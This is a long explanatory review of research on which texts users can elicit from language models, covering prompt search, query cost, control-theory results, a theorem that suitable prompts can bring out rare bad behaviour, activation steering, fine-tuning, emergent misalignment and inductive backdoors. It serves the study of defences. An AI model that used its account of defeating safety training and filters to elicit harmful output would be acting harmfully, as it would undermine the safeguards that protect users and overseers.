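A user can type out a text and ask the model to repeat it. The model will probably comply, so the text has a high probability after that prompt, but the user learns nothing. Cooper and colleagues quote the economist Tyler Cowen making a similar point about a toothpick. Measuring it from its tip to exactly the right spot and converting the length into letters can produce any message, including today's newspaper, but the message comes from the choice of where to measure.

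*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for several common types of network, every output has some input that produces it. But the inputs in the theorem are vectors of arbitrary numbers rather than typed tokens, and nothing guarantees that anyone could find them.

Under greedy decoding, each typed prompt produces exactly one output, so short prompts can reach only a small fraction of longer texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, prompts of 20 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens. The prompts can therefore produce at most one in 10⁹⁰⁰ of these texts, whatever the model has learned. Reaching every 200-token text would require prompts about as long as the texts themselves. Random sampling can produce texts beyond this limit, but getting a particular one then depends partly on chance.

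The argument shows much less about texts that make sense, because nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts are gibberish. If a writer had three sensible options for each token, there would be about 10⁹⁵ sensible texts, fewer than the number of prompts. With ten options there would be 10²⁰⁰, far more than the prompts could cover. Even then, the count doesn't identify which texts have no prompt, so a particular harmful text could still have one. A user also needs only one of the many wordings of the same content. Counting therefore shows that short prompts can't produce every text, but it can't show that a particular piece of information is out of reach.

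Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the comparison of lengths into a test. Their adversarial compression ratio for a model M and a text y is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the length of the text in tokens and x* is the shortest prompt that makes M produce exactly y under greedy decoding. They count a training text as memorised if the ratio is above one. For a 12-token quotation from *Hamlet*, they found a 4-token prompt, which gives a ratio of 3. Dictation fails the test, because a prompt that includes the whole text is at least as long as the text.

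Schwarzschild and colleagues used an automated search to find short prompts that make Pythia models produce given texts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations. For random strings of tokens, and for sentences from news articles published after the models' training, the search found only prompts at least as long as the texts themselves. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so shorter ones could exist. Still, the results are what one would expect if the models supplied much of the famous quotations and the prompts supplied the rest.

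The test needs changes to work for unseen text. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 is a few tokens long and produces thousands, even if the model follows a rule and has memorised no such list. Schwarzschild and colleagues set this case aside as a grey area because their main concern is copyright in creative works, but it is the most relevant case for unseen outputs. If the training data contain no list of the first hundred multiples of 7,919, a model that multiplies reliably could still write one in response to a short request. A high ratio would show that most of the text came from the model rather than the user, but not that the model had stored it.

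The tester would also have to choose the target in advance. Otherwise every long answer would pass. For example, a ten-token request for a sonnet about a dishwasher produces a sonnet with a high ratio, even though nobody was looking for that particular sonnet. Because a correct explanation can take many forms, the test should accept any answer that passes an independent check for correctness, rather than only one exact string.

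Even with these changes, a high ratio wouldn't show that a user could get the text. The automated search uses the target text as its guide, so whoever runs it already has the text. A user without the text lacks that guide, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ prompts of just four tokens.

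## What it means for a user to reach an output

The futility argument counts a text as within reach if its probability is above zero. But a real user has a limited budget and needs some way of judging the answers. For such a user, "reaching" an output can mean any of five things:

1. Possible: the model gives the output a probability above zero.
2. Likely on request: a plain request usually produces it.
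3. Obtainable by repeated sampling: a plain request seldom produces it, but the user can afford to keep asking until it appears.
4. Obtainable by searching over prompts: repeating a plain request would take too long, but the user can find another prompt that works.
5. Obtainable only by altering the model: the user can't find a prompt that works, but changing the model's parameters makes the output likely.

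Whether an output is possible depends only on the model and its sampling settings. Everything else on the list also depends on the user's time, money and skill, so one person can easily get an output that another could not get in practice.

### Elicitation probability and query cost

The elicitation probability, r, is the chance that one attempt with a given prompt, or way of prompting, produces a particular output. It depends on both the model and the prompt. For a sonnet about a dishwasher, r is close to one when the user asks for such a sonnet and close to zero when the user asks about the weather.

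Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, turned r into a measure of difficulty, which they devised for an experiment on image generators. One attempt fails with probability 1 − r, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The query cost Q at level α is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

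At α = 0.95, the user has a 95% chance of at least one success. The table gives the number of queries needed for three values of r, and how long they take if each attempt lasts a minute or a second.

| r | Query cost at α = 0.95 | At one minute each | At one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 14 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 50 hours | 50 minutes |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 5.7 years | 35 days |

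For small r, a user needs about 3/r queries at this level. This can be feasible even when r is one in a million, because a user who can run a thousand attempts at once, at a second each, needs less than an hour.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to repeats of one prompt under greedy decoding. An average r can also mislead. Suppose half of all phrasings of a request have an r of 0.4 and the other half have an r of zero. A user who picks a new phrasing at random for each attempt has an r of 0.2 and needs 14 attempts. A user who repeats one randomly chosen phrasing has at best an even chance of ever reaching the output. Creţu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining r for a prompting strategy, which draws a new prompt for every attempt.

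Their full measure of cost is a length of time:

t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, which is zero for someone who only types prompts, and t₂ is the time it takes to generate one output and judge it. A developer can choose a limit, such as 20 years, and check whether a given strategy would take longer. But Creţu and colleagues point out that nobody can check every possible strategy. Even if one way of prompting takes a long time, another that the developer hasn't tried may be faster.

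Finding a prompt that works also takes attempts. Suppose one candidate prompt in 1,000 works, and a working prompt has an r of 0.2. A user who tries random candidates once each needs about 15,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. After that, the user needs only 14 attempts with the same prompt for a 95% chance of another output, and anyone who learns of the prompt can skip the search.

### Recognising success

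Judging the outputs, which t₂ includes, can be the hardest part. A person can tell at a glance whether a picture shows what they asked for, and a computer can check a formal proof. But someone who asks for a translation into a language they can't read can't check the result, and more attempts only give them more translations they can't judge.

Even a fairly good check can fail when r is small. Suppose r is 0.001, and the user recognises every correct answer but also wrongly accepts one in 100 incorrect ones. Among 100,000 answers, they will accept 100 correct ones and 999 incorrect ones. They have reached the output 100 times, but any answer they act on is probably wrong.

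The four-digit code to a stranger's phone is an extreme case. A model that guesses at random will probably print the right code within about 30,000 attempts, but the user can identify it only by trying codes on the phone, which they could do without the model.

### Reaching a meaning

Several researchers have studied prompting with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by choosing its inputs. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a set of equivalent sentences. A model reaches a meaning when it produces any sentence in the set. They argue that the judgement of which sentences are equivalent has to come from outside the text, for example from human annotators.

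"Taming AI Bots" counts a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from fragments of text on the Internet. This includes false sentences and new combinations but excludes gibberish. The paper concludes that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. Controllability is a much higher standard, which requires that for any chosen meaning, some prompt makes the model express it almost certainly.

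Soatto and colleagues argue that chatbots meet this standard too, but they postulate that, at the level of meaning, a model's inputs and outputs match one to one, and that a user can find the input for a desired output by trying out prompts. This postulate comes close to assuming the conclusion. Their mathematical proof also requires that changing a single token, with the rest of the text fixed, can produce any possible next token, which is a demanding condition.

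### Steering a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that this theory leaves out meaningless text, which users are free to type. They allow any string of tokens as a prompt. For a starting text x₀ and a maximum prompt length k, their reachable set is

Rᵏ(x₀) = all outputs y for which some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before x₀, makes the model continue with y

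They call a model k-ε controllable on a dataset if at most a share ε of its target outputs fall outside this set.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports tests of three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, under greedy decoding. The starting texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the target was always a single next token. An automated search, which was given the target, looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token. Across 5,000 passages, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the true next token. Across 25 passages, it succeeded at least 85% of the time when the targets were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability.

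The results were weaker for targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most likely token to the least likely. With Falcon-7b, the search reached only 46% of them. Among those it reached, the length of prompt needed depended little on how unlikely the token had been, and a prompt of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. So a low probability after one prompt doesn't show that an output is unreachable. The figures are lower bounds, because a prompt may exist that the search didn't find.

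But a single token is a very easy target. According to Bhargava and colleagues, Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, or roughly 2 × 10⁴³ for every possible next token. When the target is longer than the prompt, there are more possible targets than prompts. A single prompt also has to make the model produce every token of the longer text in the right order. A user could instead find a new prompt for each token, but they would have to know the text already.

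A user can also steer a model to a token without getting information from it. For a given passage, most of the 75 most likely tokens are presumably not the correct continuation, yet the search could usually make the model output them. If one prompt makes a model output that the Titanic sank in 1912 and another makes it output 1911, the user can't tell from those outputs which year is right.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can do, but only for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. If the starting text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k or fewer tokens can move it back to the target. The limit loosens in proportion to k, so longer prompts can reach more outputs.

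### Plain requests with statistical guarantees

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested which outputs users can reach with plain requests. They asked three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for text with a measurable property. Depending on the task, they requested text with a chosen level of formality from 0% to 100%, a string of 1 to 10 characters, a sentence with an average word length of 2 to 10 letters, or an odd or even number. After each answer, a program measured the result and the model received an automatic message describing how it had missed. Dialogues could run for five turns, and some began with five worked examples.

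Their reachable set contains the values that dialogues from a given opening can produce, and their controllable set contains the values that are reachable from at least 90% of openings. To estimate a reachable set, they divide the possible values into N bands and sample m dialogues, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

This ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample includes every band that has probability p or more. Such a band is missing from all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, where N is the number of bands. With ten bands of formality and both p and δ at 0.05, 104 dialogues are enough for one opening. The guarantee held when Cheng and colleagues tested it on Gemma3-4B, where about 40 dialogues would have been enough.

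The models often failed. Without examples, none of them covered the full range of formality within five turns. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. Even with examples, the controllable share of the range for average word length was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. Only Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for odd or even numbers. Feedback sometimes made little difference. When asked for a text that was 96.31% formal, Qwen3-4B gave four answers in a row that scored between 99.62% and 99.72%.

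Cheng and colleagues conclude that current models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. This doesn't contradict the results for single tokens. Bhargava and colleagues looked for any prompt that would work, using a search that was given the target. Cheng and colleagues tested whether ordinary requests work from nearly every opening, and an output can easily fail that test even if some prompt produces it.

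A user may also be able to reach a value outside the controllable set. A value that comes up from 80% of openings isn't controllable by this definition, yet a user needs only one opening that works. The guarantee for a single opening doesn't establish impossibility either, because the theorem covers only bands that come up at least 5% of the time. *Controllable AI* (2026) nevertheless describes most of Gemma3-4B's formality range, in the dialogues without examples, as provably unreachable by any permitted sequence of inputs. An output with an r of 0.001 could be absent from all 104 dialogues and still appear within a few thousand attempts.

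The results may not carry over to larger models. In further tests on Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range grew with size, but accuracy improved less. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random answers. Today's leading models are far more capable than these, and Cheng and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, requests and openings they tested.

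### Can some prompt bring out any behaviour?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* offers the strongest theoretical support for the futility argument. It proves that for any behaviour a model has a chance of showing, some prompt brings it out, but the proof depends on further premises.

Spelling is a harmless example. Suppose a model was trained on American and British text, and only a small share was British. Without a prompt, it will usually write "color". A prompt that mentions a lorry and a grey pavement makes British spelling much more likely, because it is evidence that the writer is British.

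The theorem describes a model as a mixture of two sources of text, B, which behaves badly, and G, which behaves well. Before any prompt, B has a weight of w and G has a weight of 1 − w. After a prompt s, the weight of B becomes

w·B(s) / [w·B(s) + (1 − w)·G(s)]

where B(s) and G(s) are the probabilities that each source gives to the prompt. If B is much more likely than G to write s, the new weight can be close to one even when w is tiny.

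Every sentence gets a score for the behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that:

- w is above zero.
- B's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- B and G stay distinguishable. However long a text from B becomes, their predictions for the next sentence differ on average by more than β, measured by the expected logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities.

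Then, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

For example, if w is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences, using natural logarithms. Making B a thousand times rarer adds only about one and a half more. So if the theorem's premises hold, training that makes bad behaviour very rare but not impossible offers little protection against a well-chosen prompt.

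The mixture premise is a stronger assumption than it looks. The paper notes that a model's text can always be sorted into components, for example by the source of the training data, and grouped into two. But the theorem also requires a component B that keeps behaving badly after every prompt, and a nonzero probability of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that one exists. A program that picks every token at random could show any behaviour, but no prompt affects what it writes next. The premise is more plausible for real models because they respond to context. However, the split by source describes pretraining data, and it may not survive safety training, which changes the model's parameters.

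The researchers couldn't extract B and G from a real model, so they estimated β by comparing Meta's Llama 2 13B chat with a copy they had trained to be disagreeable, and got about 20. Their tests on Llama 2 fitted the predicted pattern, but two separate models are only stand-ins for two parts of one model. A trait like agreeableness also shows in almost every sentence, so its β is likely to be large. If B differed from G only in an occasional technical detail, β could be far smaller. At a β of 0.01, the prompt in the example above would need about 2,400 sentences.

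Prompt length can therefore be a real obstacle, and the paper suggests that limiting it could in theory serve as a safeguard. If the developer puts its own instructions before the user's text, the required prompt grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies similarly increase the amount of text the user needs. But generating n answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences to the required prompt, or about one for 100 answers at a β of 5.

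A user also has to find the prompt. The proof constructs it by sampling from B, which users can't access directly. This makes the prompt harder to find, but not impossible, since a substitute model worked in the experiments.

The theorem is about the average score of the next sentence, and many different sentences can count as disagreeable. Far fewer correctly answer a hard technical question. A prompt can make the model more likely to produce text it already associates with a topic, but the theorem doesn't imply that this text contains the right answer. The theorem therefore supports the futility argument much better for broad tendencies such as rudeness than for specialised knowledge.

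### Altering the model

Someone with access to a model's parameters can also change its internal states while it runs, commonly through activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to those states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly general assumptions that, almost surely, no typed prompt produces the resulting states. Only finitely many prompts fit within a length limit, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost never coincides with one of them.

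Mishra and colleagues tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer and found that the steered states were far from any that a typed token produced. When they looked for the prompt nearest to a steered state, they mostly got the original prompt back, and it gave the ordinary answer. They conclude that success with steering isn't evidence that users of a closed-weight model can get the same behaviour by typing.

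The theorem is about internal states, but a user cares about text. Two different states can produce the same words, and Mishra and colleagues accept that a prompt may produce similar behaviour in another way. A model's behaviour under steering therefore doesn't settle which outputs prompts can or can't produce.

Someone who directly controls a model's input vectors can make it produce text it has never seen. Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model's training ended. They supplied the information themselves by choosing input vectors to fit that sentence.

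A more practical method is fine-tuning the model on examples that the user chooses. Creţu and colleagues report that this usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor for the image generators they studied. They therefore argue that a good defence for an open-weight model would make successful fine-tuning about as hard as training a new model from scratch, while a defence for a closed-weight model should aim to make users need a very large number of queries. This distinction isn't strict, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service for closed models.

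Fine-tuning can bring out what a model has already learned or teach it something new. If a model writes good French only after its user has trained it on a million French pages, most of that French came from the user, but if ten pages are enough, the model must have learned most of it before fine-tuning.

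## How models come to produce what they never saw

Pretraining makes the texts in the corpus more probable. For less obvious reasons, it also makes some other texts probable, such as a correct answer to a sum that nobody has printed, while leaving most as improbable as gibberish. Part of the explanation is the mathematical fact that examples alone can contain enough information to identify new valid texts. In experiments, models can also combine skills they learned separately and draw conclusions from scattered facts, though they often fail at both.

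### What examples alone can teach

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied whether a program can learn to produce new, valid strings from nothing but examples. They treat a language as any infinite set of strings and describe a game between a program and an opponent:

1. The opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the program can consult.
2. The opponent reveals strings from that language one at a time, in any order, and must reveal every string eventually.
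3. After each string, the program outputs a string that it hasn't yet seen. Nobody tells it whether its output is valid.

The program succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are new and valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning one whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list is infinite.

One of their examples uses whole numbers in place of strings. Each language is a sequence with equal steps that either goes up forever from a starting number or runs forever in both directions. Suppose the opponent reveals 7 and 12. Every language that contains both also contains 17, 22, 27 and so on, so the program can safely output these, but it can't yet determine whether the steps are five or one. No program is guaranteed to ever settle on the right language, because the opponent can wait until it guesses that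 the sequence starts at the lowest number revealed so far, and then reveal a lower one.

In a harder version, each language also includes a finite set of arbitrary extra numbers, so the examples never prove that any new number belongs to the language. A program can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers revealed so far and adding their difference to the larger one. Its outputs may be wrong for a long time. They become reliable once the opponent has revealed all the extra numbers and at least two larger numbers from the sequence, but the program can't detect when this has happened.

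For an arbitrary list, the algorithm discards every language missing any of the examples. It then looks for languages contained in every remaining language before them on the list, and uses the last one it has found so far. Eventually this is always the true language or a part of it, so every string in it is valid.

The theorem assumes that the true language is on the list, that the program can check whether a string belongs to any listed language, and that all the examples are genuine. It concerns a designed algorithm, not a trained neural network. It also requires very little novelty. If the language is grammatical English, a program could succeed by printing "1 is a number", "2 is a number" and so on, skipping any sentence it has already seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm may draw on an ever narrower part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024)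 observes that their definition allows a program to leave out some valid strings. So the theorem doesn't imply that a program will ever produce a particular unseen text.

It also doesn't specify how many examples are enough. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) studied this question in a paper also called *Language Generation in the Limit*. Suppose two languages have exactly a million strings in common. An opponent can reveal those million first, and any new string the program then picks will be missing from at least one of the languages. The program therefore needs more than a million examples before its output is guaranteed to be valid.

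Arenas and colleagues prove that for regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow double-exponentially with the number of languages. A language is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check its strings. For three languages, ten-state machines and a two-letter alphabet, they prove that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰¹, are enough. For context-free languages, which allow nested structures such as matched brackets, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number in every case, even for two languages.

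These are worst cases, in which the opponent chooses the least helpful order. Real text has regularities that a model can use, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan see no reason to ignore them. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends the analysis to noisy examples, prompts and feedback. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) proves that the guarantee also fails in general if the program must avoid a second, harmful language.

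### Combining separately learned skills

A stricter test of novelty is whether a model can produce combinations that its training data doesn't contain. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) ask a model for a short text on a given topic that shows a given set of skills. In one example, the model had to write at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts the reader) and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). Each skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so the training data probably covers each one separately.

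The number of ways to choose k skills from a list of N is

N! / [k! × (N − k)!]

A set of 1,000 skills contains 41 billion combinations of four and 8.3 trillion combinations of five. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) suggest that there may be tens of thousands of elementary skills. Even 10,000 would give 416 trillion combinations of four, more than 17 times the number of tokens used to pretrain Beam.

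However, a long document that uses 20 skills contains 4,845 sets of four, so a corpus can cover more combinations than it has documents. The argument is stronger for short texts, which have room for only a few skills. The Skill-Mix test also used only 101 skills and 100 topics. A large corpus has at least as many sentences as there are combinations of five of those skills and a topic, so Yu and colleagues relied instead on how rare the skills and topics are.

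They estimated that, after the removal of 17 common skills, an average skill appears with a frequency of at most 0.0144 and an average topic with a frequency of at most 0.0022. They put the size of RedPajama, a public training corpus, at 50 billion sentences or fewer. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that match a random combination of five skills and a topic is at most

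0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

The corpus would therefore contain at most about 7 in 100 such combinations. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 in 100. Even if its successes included every combination in the corpus, at least about 5 of the 12 would be new. For combinations of six skills, the corpus would contain at most about 1 in 1,000, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 in 100.

The result calls for caution because GPT-4 had three attempts at each combination and graded its own answers, although Yu and colleagues spot-checked the grades. They also verified only for pairs that skills occur independently, and passages that use one rhetorical device may well use several. But for six skills, the estimate would have to be about 80 times too low for the corpus to account for all of GPT-4's successes. At the time, they found no similar evidence for any other model.

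Arora and Goyal offer a theory of how such abilities arise. They treat each piece of text as the product of a random set of skills, all of which a reader needs to understand it. A model's prediction errors fall predictably as the model and its corpus grow. Under the theory, this means the model also makes fewer errors on texts that need several skills at once, including combinations absent from the corpus. The theory implies that competence improves almost as fast on combinations as on single skills. But it assumes that the sets of skills are random and that a model's prediction errors closely track its mistakes on multiple-choice questions about a text. It also addresses understanding text rather than writing it, and doesn't describe how training produces the ability inside the model.

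Models may learn to combine skills from examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small open models on about 14,000 texts by GPT-4. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then asked the models to combine other skills, such as logic and common-sense reasoning. For combinations of three skills, fine-tuning raised the success rate of Llama 2 13B from 4% to 37%, and that of Mistral 7B from 8% to 49%.

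Fine-tuning Llama only on texts that each used a single skill raised its success rate at combining three skills to just 5%, so the improvement from fine-tuning on texts that combined skills came mostly from practice at combining. That improvement didn't extend far beyond the combinations Llama had practiced. Its success rate rose from 1% to 9% with four skills, more than any of the fine-tuning texts had, but reached only 2% with five.

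Deleting every example of a harmful combination from the training data may not prevent a model from producing it, because the model can learn both the parts and how to combine them from harmless texts.

### Hidden capabilities

A model can also become able to produce a combination before a plain request will get it to do so. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports this in small diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by an input that describes the picture. In the main experiment, the input was a set of numbers for the colour and size of a circle. The training data had 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue circles.

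Early in training, when prompted for a small blue circle, the models drew something close to what they had seen, such as a circle of the right size but the wrong colour. They learned to separate red from blue sooner when the colours contrasted more in the training pictures, and to separate the two sizes sooner when the sizes differed more.

Park and colleagues then tested copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They tried to get a small blue circle in three ways:

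- Plain prompting gave the model the normal values for "small" and "blue".
- Overprompting gave it an exaggerated value for the colour, a stronger blue than the normal one.
- Latent intervention, a form of activation steering, added or subtracted the components that stand for a colour or size.

In five training runs, no method produced the circle before about 6,000 training steps. From then on, overprompting and latent intervention worked consistently. Plain prompting reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

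To find out what the later training added, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that processes the input and put it into copies saved earlier in training. If the finished model responded to plain prompts, so did the copies saved after about the point where the other methods started to work. This suggests that the model first learned to combine colour and size, and only later learned to connect the normal input to that ability.

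Incomplete descriptions widened the gap between what the models could draw and what plain prompts produced. In a version with triangles, half of the descriptions of red triangles left out the colour. Overprompting produced the unseen blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, but plain prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. When every description of a red triangle left out the colour, the models drew only red triangles. In a more realistic test with photographs of celebrities, plain prompts for an unseen combination, a woman wearing a hat, failed throughout 2 million training steps, but adjusting the internal states produced such pictures.

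A simple adjustment reliably produced the missing combination, so these models encoded it in a much stronger sense than giving it a probability above zero. But the result doesn't show that a model can have a capability that no prompt can elicit. Overprompting changes the input, so the small blue circle could be produced by a modified request even when the plain one failed. The researchers also knew exactly which features to strengthen, which users often won't know.

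It is uncertain how far the finding extends. Language models take text, so a user can't strengthen "blue" the way they could raise a number, though they can rephrase the request. Park and colleagues suspect that hidden capabilities are common in generative models, but note that their concepts were simple and their data mostly synthetic. Combining a colour and a size is also much easier than writing a long explanation in which each step depends on the one before.

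*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a related effect in language models. The researchers first trained a model to link two behaviours, one of which was a preference for owls. After this stage, the model rarely or never showed either behaviour. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers in which it named the owl as its favourite animal, and the other behaviour became more common as well. Without the first stage, the same fine-tuning increased only the preference for owls. The pattern held for all three pairs of behaviours tested. A link between behaviours can therefore stay hidden until further training reveals it, although the researchers had created these links deliberately.

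### Conclusions that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can reach an unstated conclusion during training and then report it, without seeing the evidence in a prompt or writing out any reasoning. The paper calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning.

In their best-known task, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with made-up names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city. In principle, distances to three cities are enough to fix a point on the globe, but any single statement leaves many possibilities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer. City 50337 was Paris, and the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

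When asked to name the city, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use the city's identity to answer multiple-choice questions about food eaten there, giving the correct option an average probability of 57% even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The training data contained no questions of either kind.

The other four tasks used coins and mathematics:

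| Task | Training data | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | The identity of the city | Correct name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of individual coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but its probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions | The definition of each function | Correct for most simple functions, weaker for more complex ones |
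| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they were | Above the baseline but poor overall |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | The value of each hidden number | Average probability of 80% for the correct value |

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked for an immediate answer. It essentially failed on the locations, coins and parity tasks. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the answers during training rather than when asked.

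The results count against the filtering argument, because deleting every document that states a fact leaves the documents that imply it. But the tasks made the inference unusually easy. Each city had about 5,000 training statements, all on the same subject and with the same label. The models already had extensive information about Paris and only had to connect it to a new name. They were also weak at combining two inferred facts, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one learned function to the output of another.

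For these reasons, Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. Today's models are far more capable, and in this study GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on. It is still unclear how well models can infer complicated facts when the evidence is scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

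In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a different kind of inference, abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no examples of their replies. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched the description of one chatbot, and asked the model its name.

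After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. GPT-4o gave the name Pangolin 49% of the time without seeing any replies, which makes its success with that chatbot less impressive.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A model that had already learned the description of Axolotl averaged about 50% such words after four rounds, while a model without that knowledge needed all seven. So a corpus that only describes a behaviour can make that behaviour easier to train later.

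### Broad effects of narrow training

Models can also generalise in ways that nobody intended. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

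One possible explanation is that old bird names are evidence of an old text, just as the words "lorry" and "pavement" and the spelling "grey" are evidence of a British writer. On this account, the model learned about the 19th century in pretraining, and fine-tuning only made it more likely to produce that period's writing.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a similar effect with politics. They fine-tuned a model on 200 dry questions about economics, with answers that leaned left or right. The model then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Data about musical taste, such as a preference for country music, also had this effect.

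Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Betley and colleagues caution that explaining an effect afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalise from new data.

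The side effects of narrow fine-tuning also vary. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 models made by fine-tuning eight base models on 13 narrow datasets. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on a standard test for broadly harmful answers, although other measurements showed more discrimination. Models fine-tuned on flawed mathematics data also scored zero, although they had become more deceptive. A developer who checks a model only for the side effects seen in earlier experiments could therefore miss others.

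### Where generalisation fails

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that models which write out their reasoning mostly reproduce patterns from their training data. They trained small models from scratch on two operations with strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so "APPLE" becomes "NCCYR". The other moves the first letter to the end, so "APPLE" becomes "PPLEA". Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate step.

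The models' answers were always exactly right on pairs of operations from the training data. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth got the whole solution right in only 0.01% of cases, even though they had seen both operations. In a closer analysis, their reasoning steps were right every time but their final answers almost never were. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four.

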